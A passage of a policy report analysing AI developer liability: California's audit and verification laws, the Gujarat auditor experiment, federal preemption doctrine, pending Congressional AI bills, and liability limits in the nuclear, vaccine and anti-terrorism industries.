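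The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the clause. In a letter to McNerney, BSA (2026) objected that the bill doesn't explain who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether it applies. The objection is valid because on 24 August legislators had removed the commission and its duty to write safety standards but kept the reference to identified standards in the clause on lawsuits. Working groups will now advise the Government Operations Agency on identifying standards, and nobody yet knows what a court will accept as one.

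BSA also predicted that companies would feel pressure to get audits for defensive reasons, even though the law makes them voluntary. It wanted a guarantee that nobody could use the lack of an audit, by itself, to prove negligence. The final law provides only the narrower protection that failing to comply with a standard doesn't establish liability on its own. The pressure to get audited could be useful if audits were demanding, but companies would buy easy ones mainly to show to juries.

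An audit would be limited evidence about the hospital attack, because the law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, much of that law is SB 53, which concerns catastrophes. An auditor could do this job perfectly without asking whether the model would help an attacker shut down one hospital. IVOs are supposed to have broader expertise in assessing AI risks, but no developer has to hire one.

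According to AI Frontiers, a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 creates a pilot scheme with up to five independent verification organizations, whose certification would help companies in court without shielding them entirely. Connecticut courts may be among the first to decide how much a certificate proves.

### What AB 1405 requires of auditors

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote a companion law, AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day (final text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state. An auditor must describe its methods to the state and keep the evidence behind its findings for ten years. Its report must list any deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, and identify what the auditor couldn't examine.

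The record could help the hospital. If the auditor wrote that the developer had refused access to its monitoring system, the developer would have trouble presenting the audit as proof of care. But AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give its report to anyone except the company it audited, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The hospital would probably have to sue first and then ask the court to order the report's disclosure.

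AB 1405 also contains rules on auditors' independence. Auditors can't audit their own work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They can't assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An individual auditor can't seek a job with the company during the audit, but can take one afterwards. Earlier versions of the bill required a 12-month wait, which would have made it harder for a developer to reward a friendly auditor with a job.

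If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can refer it to the Attorney General and, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, remove it from the registry. Accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's standards, and their existing licensing board investigates complaints against them. The state agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

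Neither law changes who chooses and pays the auditor. Under AB 1405, an auditor can take reasonable pay from the company it audits and still count as independent. SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) accept market rates as long as its pay doesn't depend on the result. The problem of who pays extends well beyond California. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs, and Anthropic's leaked draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

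### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required many polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly divide 473 plants into two groups for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). One group kept the existing system.

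In the other group, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors often wrote down figures just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

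Some of the same audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new system. This suggests the old arrangement caused much of the false reporting, since replacing dishonest firms can't explain a change in the same firm's behaviour. It also supports Charlie Bullock's warning that auditors will compete to be lenient. California bans pay that depends on the result, but the ban does little to prevent this competition.

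The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. It introduced several changes at once, so it is hard to know how much each one contributed. Auditing a chimney is also much easier than auditing a model, because an engineer can return with the same instrument and show that the first reading was false. Two honest experts could test the same model for hacking ability and disagree because one of them was better at getting it to show its full ability.

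### Certified breast implants

A French case shows what can happen when a certifier examines the wrong thing. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. European law required a private certifier to check such products, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to assess its design documents and quality system. PIP was secretly filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone.

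TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It didn't discover the fraud, which French government inspectors found in March 2010. PIP collapsed, so women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland instead.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or inspect the company's business records, but had to act if evidence suggested something was wrong. Whether patients could recover damages depended on national law. German courts rejected Schmitt's claim, but a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021 in a case other women had brought.

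This case is a warning about certificates for AI developers, although it involved deliberate fraud, which is harder to catch than carelessness, and nobody showed that TÜV Rheinland had lowered its standards to keep a client. A certifier might assess a developer's written procedures and the version of a model the developer submits, while customers use a version with weaker filters. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, each certifier would have decided how large an update had to be before the developer needed a new certificate. If the model that helped the intruder had changed since its last assessment, the certificate might have protected the developer while providing little information about that model.

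### Remedies for a field with few clients

Paying assessors from a common fund looks like the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. Developers could pay a fee to the state, which would hire the assessors. Suppose instead that there are five frontier developers and two of them pay an assessor directly, in equal amounts. Losing one would halve the assessor's income from frontier work, whereas an accounting firm with thousands of clients can survive a quarrel with one much more easily. Anthropic's June framework also proposed pooled funding, so at least one of the companies that would pay for it has accepted the idea.

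Pooling the money would do less if developers could still choose their assessors. Random assignment addresses this, but it requires several assessors with similar skills. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in avoiding audits, but they were probably right about the shortage. Random assignment makes no difference if, for example, only one expert on biological weapons is available. A public body could start by choosing the assessors itself and rotating them between developers, then introduce random assignment as the field grows.

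Repeat checks would need to focus on questions with clear answers. A second assessor could confirm that the developer ran the tests it reported, that the assessed model matches the one on sale, and that the monitoring system was switched on. Surprise inspections would help with the last two. Paying assessors for accuracy would be risky for now, because nobody has a reliable independent measure of how dangerous a model is. Without one, an assessor might earn a bonus for agreeing with a second assessor who had made the same mistake.

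Making assessors liable would give them a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't guarantee that victims get paid. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she relied on the magazine's seal of approval to buy new shoes and slipped in them. The hospital's claim would be harder because it never relied on a certificate for the intruder's model. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court mostly protected accountants from negligence suits by people other than their clients, partly because an auditor could owe far more than its share of the blame.

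A small nonprofit assessor also couldn't pay for the damage from a large cyberattack. If the certificate had protected the developer, the hospital could only claim against an organisation with very little money. AI Frontiers suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk. The insurer would still need good tests to set a price, but it would have a strong reason to pay for better ones. Liability for assessors makes more sense for false statements, such as reporting a test that never took place, than for honest mistakes about a risk that nobody can yet measure well.

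The threat of losing a licence is weak if the government is reluctant to carry it out. If there were three licensed assessors and the state revoked one's licence, that assessor's clients might have nowhere else to go, particularly if they needed a certificate to keep their legal protection, so officials would be tempted to give the assessor another chance. SB 813 helps by allowing suspension as well as termination, so the state could stop an assessor from taking new work while investigating it. The state would also need a replacement ready, perhaps from its own staff or a federal body such as CAISI.

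Pooled fees and public assignment should therefore come first, because they directly address the reason an assessor might be lenient and don't require a mature science of testing. But they wouldn't make an uncertain test reliable. Even a completely independent assessor could certify the model that later helped the intruder, because nobody had yet worked out how to test for that kind of attack. While that remains likely, a certificate should count in court only as evidence, as it does under SB 813. The developer could then benefit from a rigorous assessment, and the hospital could still show the jury what the assessor missed.

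## How would the bills in Congress change liability and state law?

California decided that an audit should count only as evidence, and it did not change the hospital's negligence claim. Congress could override that decision through preemption, even in a bill that appears to be only about safety reports.

### Two patients with different results

Under express preemption, Congress states in the statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find implied preemption, for example where a company can't obey both federal and state law, or where a state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Either kind can block claims for damages under state law as well as state regulations.

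In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one against Charles Riegel, who had sued after a catheter burst in his coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved that model after a detailed safety review. Congress had barred states from imposing any safety "requirement" on medical devices approved this way that was "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The clause didn't mention lawsuits, but the Court held that negligence and strict liability claims impose requirements in the ordinary meaning of the word. The ruling covers claims over design, testing, manufacturing, labelling and marketing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012). Patients can still sue if the state duty matches a federal one.

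Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug and some of it entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that a state jury couldn't demand a stronger label. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), and she kept her $6.7 million award, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in drug labeling case* (2009). Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA.

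Both products had federal approval, so approval alone can't explain the different results. Noonan (2009) points out that Congress included a savings clause for state law when it revised the drug statute in 1962 and left drugs out of the preemption clause it wrote for devices in 1976. The Court took Congress's long silence about drug lawsuits as strong evidence that it wanted them to continue.

A savings clause doesn't always preserve a claim. Federal car safety law stated that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court rejected a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, because the Transportation Department had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a federal agency deliberately left it free to choose between safeguards. That argument would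 be much weaker if the agency had simply not required a particular safeguard. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a man sue over his wife's death from a boat propeller even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards.

The exact wording of a preemption clause has become more important since these cases. Courts used to presume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers, but in 2016 the Supreme Court dropped that presumption for express preemption clauses, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its guide to preemption.

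### The White House and misuse by others

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page legislative framework asking Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". One of its recommendations that bears directly on the hospital is that Congress should stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as quoted in Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*.

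The intruder's attack was unlawful conduct by a third party, so the developer would rely on this clause. The hospital could reply that damages compensate a victim and aren't a penalty, and that it was suing over the developer's own poor safeguards. The White House wanted states to keep their "generally applicable" laws, which include negligence law, so the framework supports arguments on both sides.

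Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) reads the clause as a liability shield that may not apply if the model failed to work as designed. The law firm advises AI companies to keep logs and authorisation records so they can prove a third party caused the harm. Those records might help the hospital instead if they showed that a filter missed requests from the intruder that it should have caught. The line between a model's failure and a third party's misuse is especially hard to draw for generative AI, because the developer's design and the user's input together produce the output, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains.

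The clause could also affect pending cases against OpenAI differently. It would give the company an argument against the suit over the Florida State University shooting and the one by Suzanne Adams's estate, because both concern killings. The clause would help much less against suits by parents whose children died by suicide, because those suits may involve no unlawful third party.

Just Security also objects to relying on general laws. It describes a strategy in which the industry tells legislators that existing law covers AI, then tells judges that it doesn't fit. OpenAI's argument in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service and not a product illustrates the problem. A company is entitled to raise that defence, but legislators shouldn't count product liability as a safeguard against AI harms while courts are deciding whether it applies.

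The framework had no legal force, and the administration became more willing to regulate over the following months. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability exemption for AI companies. It isn't certain which request he meant, but it was most likely the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted for safety talks between rival developers, since that request was current in September. OpenAI had asked for liability protection in March 2025 but had since disclaimed "blanket" safe harbours. If Bessent meant the waiver, he was refusing to protect developers from claims of collusion, and the hospital can't infer anything about its own claim from his answer. If he meant liability for harm caused by models, his position would be hard to reconcile with the misuse clause the White House had proposed six months earlier.

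### Five texts

Members of Congress have written bills that differ widely on liability. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Three senators were negotiating another bill in September. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft in March. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, dates from September 2025.

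| Text | Main duties | Enforcer | State law displaced | Private lawsuits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside assessment | Federal and state attorneys general | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Common-law claims survive | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Similar, with stricter duties for the largest developers | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Rules on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports, with no end date | General laws survive; assessors get near immunity | In House committee, September 2026 |
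| Senate negotiators' draft | Design models to prevent catastrophes | Federal government, which could block models | State AI laws, scope unsettled | Unsettled | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| Blackburn's draft | Prevent foreseeable harm, take part in federal evaluations | Injured people and federal authorities | Varies by title, mostly where laws conflict | New federal claims; common law survives | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
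| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable design and warnings | Injured people, federal and state attorneys general | Only conflicting laws | New federal product liability claims | Introduced September 2025, sent to Senate committee |

### The June draft and the word "regulating"

Most of the safety duties in the Great American AI Act come from the state frontier laws. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire private assessors licensed by CAISI, but no agency could veto a release. The sponsors wanted to authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this in *A view from DC* with the state laws, which cap total fines at $1 million to $3 million.

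The hospital's claim would survive. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* that the draft expressly preserves common-law remedies, laws of general applicability, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. Its *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) includes product liability among those remedies.

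Sparing common law by name was sensible because "regulating" can have a broad meaning. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 to 1. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document on the moratorium, Supreme Court precedent treats common law and product liability claims as forms of regulating. On that reading, the moratorium could have blocked a wrongful death claim by the family of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

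The June draft would leave judges free to develop negligence law for AI, but it might stop state legislatures from changing that law. For example, a state statute that made developers strictly liable for cyberattacks their models carried out would be specific to AI, so neither the exception for common law nor the exception for general laws would clearly protect it. Supporters of the statute could say that it concerns harm after deployment, but a developer could answer that the only practical way to avoid paying damages would be to train or test the model differently.

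Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks courts would probably accept that kind of argument. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and expects judges to ask what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, but federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court treated the sales ban as a regulation of slaughterhouses.

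Bullock therefore expects the draft to displace much more than California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. His list includes Texas's AI act and Colorado's replacement law, and he thinks some child safety rules for chatbots would be at risk because companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. Trahan's office gave a shorter list: the three frontier laws, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

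The sponsors could have settled this disagreement by naming the laws they wanted to displace. Bullock considers the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, partly because federal officials could write detailed rules for auditors, which Illinois lacks the capacity to do. He still judges it harmful overall as written, because it would also block state laws that legislators haven't yet thought of. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

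### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside assessment, and incident reporting. A strict liability statute for cyberattacks would probably fall outside all three, so states would have more freedom to legislate than under the June draft.

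The sponsors also removed two protections. The preemption would no longer expire after three years, and the savings clause no longer names common law. The clause preserves "generally applicable" laws and requirements that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". Ordinary negligence law fits that description, but the developer's lawyers would point to the omission of common law. They would also point to the word "requirement", which the Supreme Court read to include common-law duties when it ruled against Riegel.

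The hospital's claim about weak filters and poor account monitoring would be fairly safe, because neither involves disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. A claim that the developer should have warned the public about its model's hacking ability would be less safe, because the bill's definition of disclosure covers information about a model's capabilities given to any "member of the public, or other person", if it relates to catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that a jury awarding damages for a missing warning would be imposing a state disclosure rule.

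Riegel's lawyers had argued that general duties of care weren't aimed at medical devices, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. The hospital has a stronger case because the FRONTIER Act has an express exception for general laws, which the device statute lacked. The hospital would probably win, perhaps after a year of appeals. Adding "including common-law claims for damages" to the exception would avoid that litigation.

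The bill keeps the casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help someone make or release. An attack that killed 60 patients could qualify, even with a human in charge throughout, if the intruder's code counted as a cyber weapon and the model gave help that wasn't publicly available. SB 53 would probably exclude that attack.

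### A gap between old rules and new ones

The word "new" is also ambiguous. A state could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new, because developers have had them since January 2026. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) states that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A judge who followed that explanation would rule that the clause displaces all three laws, though one who focused on the text might question whether "new" can cover obligations that already exist.

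If the sponsors are right about what the bill means, the state duties would end before most of the federal ones began. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, states would lose the power to enforce their rules that day, because the preemption clause has no delayed start. The Commerce Department would have until 30 June to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers wouldn't have to publish a federal framework or arrange their first compliance audit until 1 January 2028. Independent assessment of the largest developers would start even later, a year after the department had licensed an assessor able to take on a client.

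Companies might keep publishing frameworks in the meantime, as they did before SB 53. But California couldn't penalise a company for breaking its promises, and the hospital's lawyers would have fewer legally required documents to use as evidence. Congress could prevent this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

In return, state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. They would have to opt in to receive federal reports and normally give notice before suing. They would have to wait if the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violation. This gives states more power than a purely federal scheme would. The fines are also larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day, but none of that money would go to victims, and the bill gives them no right to sue over a breach.

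In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes some of the July changes but still objects to the preemption clause. The group also complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Immunity for assessors

The FRONTIER Act contains a very strong liability shield for the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that assess developers, but none for the developers themselves. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. OpenAI supports the independent verification provision.

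If a catastrophic risk that an IVO had assessed then came about, nobody could sue the IVO for the resulting losses under federal or state law. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a business that had lost only money or property couldn't recover anything from the IVO. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases, and couldn't demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed. An IVO that had followed its obligations and the applicable rules couldn't be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

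There is a reasonable case for some protection, because there are few assessors and their tests are still uncertain. The developer would also remain liable, so victims could still sue their main defendant. But the protection covers every kind of carelessness, including failing to run a test that the IVO had promised to run. The department could revoke the IVO's licence, though the bill sets no fine for an IVO that misrepresents its findings.

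The shield also repeats an oddity of Illinois's SB 3444. An IVO that carelessly missed a flaw could still face a claim if 40 people died, but not if 60 did. Congress could instead cap an assessor's liability and keep it liable for false statements about what it had checked.

A developer could win an IVO's approval and still have been careless in the sense that matters to the hospital. Under the bill, assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers $10 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $5 million filter would have cut that harm by $100 million. The model would pass easily without the filter. Leaving it out would still be careless, because negligence depends on whether a particular precaution was worth taking.

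If an IVO recommended that filter, the largest developers would have to explain within 14 days what they intended to do about it. The IVO would then give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The bill sets no penalty for declining the recommendation, though the Commerce Department could write rules that require some corrections. Until it did, a developer's strongest reason to install the filter might be that a jury could read the IVO's opinion.

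### Federal orders and state judges

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last up to 45 days and could take effect before the developer had a chance to respond. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

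This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Bullock writes that in June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and he argues that Congress should replace such improvised decisions with a proper procedure. The exclusivity rule does not mention state courts, so a California judge hearing the state's suit over the Hugging Face break-in could probably still order OpenAI to stop running a model. Anthropic's leaked draft might have prevented such an order.

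A decision not to suspend a model shouldn't defeat the hospital's claim either. The Secretary would have found only that no catastrophe was imminent, and would not have approved the model's safeguards the way the FDA had approved Riegel's catheter. The boat propeller case supports this conclusion.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

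### A duty of care that could work either way

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill that month. According to Reuters, as cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would create a duty of care requiring the most advanced developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

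A bill that imposes a "duty of care" may not help victims. The phrase comes from negligence law, but a statute can use it and let only the government enforce the duty. The hospital would then gain no new claim, and whether it kept its old one would depend on the preemption clause. If the clause displaced only state statutes aimed at AI, the hospital could sue as before. If it displaced any state "requirement" related to AI safety, the developer could argue that Congress had replaced the general duty with a narrower one about catastrophes, and that an attack with one death isn't a catastrophe.

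### Bills that would make suing easier

Blackburn's draft, the Trump America AI Act, would instead expose developers to federal claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). The harms covered include financial loss as well as injury and property damage. Covering financial loss could matter a great deal to the hospital, since the economic loss rule might otherwise prevent it from recovering nine days of lost income.

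In many design defect cases, victims have to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. Blackburn's draft would remove that requirement when the design was "manifestly unreasonable". It would also hold businesses that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a model liable for harm as if they were developers, and it would bar contracts from waiving victims' rights or unreasonably limiting liability. A developer that refused to take part in mandatory federal evaluations could be fined at least $1 million a day.

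The draft's general savings clause protects any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Blackburn would also repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. That 1996 law protects online services from many claims over what their users post. The repeal would probably matter little to the hospital, because the model itself wrote the code, but it would remove a defence that some AI companies might try.

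The draft's product liability rules closely resemble those in Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act. That bill would classify AI systems as products, so the family of the patient who died could sue without first having to establish that an AI system is a product, which is the question dividing OpenAI and the families in San Francisco. Developers would be liable for unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and dangerously defective products. States could enforce stronger protections of their own. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

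These two texts show that a national rule doesn't have to reduce liability. Developers would face one federal set of product liability claims, but state claims would continue alongside them, so the law would not be completely uniform. The drawback is that strict liability would apply to models with large public benefits, which Ramakrishnan warns against.

On 7 October 2026, a House Democrat floated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

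Congress has passed very little AI law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, shows one enacted statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025 on sexual images shared without consent. The RISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and the AI LEAD Act will all lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

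## What did limits on liability do in other industries?

Congress has limited the liability of whole industries before, and it has asked for very different things in return. The laws in this table protect nuclear plants, vaccine makers, sellers of anti-terrorism products and online platforms.

| Industry and law | What the industry gives | How victims get paid | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Compulsory insurance, and a share of the bill for other owners' accidents | By insurers, then by all reactor owners, up to about $16.3 billion | Congress moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry |
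| Vaccines: National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act (1986) | A tax on each dose, on top of federal licensing | From a public fund, without proof of fault | The Supreme Court read the protection broadly in 2011 |
| Anti-terrorism products: SAFETY Act (2002) | Government review of each product, and insurance | By the seller's insurer, up to a cap | No major change |
| Online platforms: Section 230 (1996) | Nothing | By whoever posted the material | Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, and some courts narrowed the rest |

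### Reactor owners pay for each other's accidents

Congress capped utilities' liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act because nobody knew what a serious reactor accident would cost, and utilities didn't want to build reactors while their liability was unlimited. In exchange, the owner of each plant must now buy $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds about $15 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge brings the total, including the insurance, to roughly $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Above that, Congress would have to decide whether victims get more and where the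 money comes from.

The owner of a nuclear plant pays for an accident even if a supplier or contractor caused it, so victims know whom to claim against. After a severe enough release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides which releases are that severe, and it ruled that the release from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was not. In less severe cases, several federal appeals courts have treated the federal radiation limits as the standard of care, which makes staying within them close to a complete defence.

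Victims of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident still got some money quickly. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit didn't end until 2003, and the insurers paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs.

No American accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance, so the shared layer is untested. It could pay slowly, because an owner can't be made to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full sum would take more than six years. Under other caps, the first victims to win judgments might take all the money. Congress addressed this by requiring a federal court to approve a plan for sharing out the remaining money once payments pass 15 per cent of the available funds.

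Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damages from the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation. Damages to the public there have exceeded $90 billion. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, so victims would go without more than $42 billion unless Congress provided it.

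The nuclear industry pays for much more of its protection than it once did. In 1957 owners bought $60 million of insurance and the government promised another $500 million. Congress began replacing that public money with owners' contributions in 1975, but reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts don't join this shared layer of coverage. One design puts six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water, and such a plant would need at most $74 million of insurance. The threshold applies to each reactor separately, even though six in one building can fail together. A legislator drafting a threshold for AI models might consider whether several models below it could also fail together.

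Sharing liability for accidents gives each nuclear plant owner a reason to care how carefully the others operate. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. They also feared stricter regulation and public hostility, so it is hard to tell how much shared liability influenced their decision.

### A fund for vaccine injuries

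In the early 1980s, growing numbers of parents sued the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, as the Supreme Court later recounted. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund.

A family now files its claim against the government, in a special federal court, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the court also presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings but pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. Congress hasn't raised those figures since 1986. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The fund has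 paid out more than $5 billion.

A family can reject the fund's decision and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled six to two in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that it can't argue that the vaccine should have had a safer design. It can still sue over a contaminated batch. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling left nobody to make manufacturers keep up with advances in science. One reassuring example from before the ruling is a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, which replaced the old one in the 1990s, when the fund already existed and most families used it.

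Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate federal programme, where officials decide them without a court and families pay their own lawyers. By mid-2025, the programme had compensated only a few dozen of more than 10,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.

### Review by an agency, or no conditions

Under the SAFETY Act, a company that sells something like a bomb scanner or a stadium security service can submit it to the Department of Homeland Security for review. If the department approves, the company's liability after a terrorist attack can't exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry. Victims can't win punitive damages, and no public fund covers their losses above the cap. For products the department also certifies as safe and effective, courts presume that the seller has a complete defence. Victims can defeat that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful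 misconduct in the company's application.

This is much more demanding than Illinois's SB 3444, under which nobody had to judge a developer's documents. The department reviews the particular product, its approval normally expires after five to eight years, and the protection lapses if the company significantly changes the product without permission. A developer that adjusts its models almost weekly would find that last condition hard to meet.

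Courts have rarely tested the act, partly because it applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an attack an act of terrorism. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM asked courts to rule that the act protected it, because the concert's security firm had a certificate. The Secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled with the victims for $800 million before any court decided whether the act protected it.

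Congress wrote Section 230 after a New York court held in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling made moderation legally risky. Congress could have protected only services that moderated responsibly, but it protected all of them.

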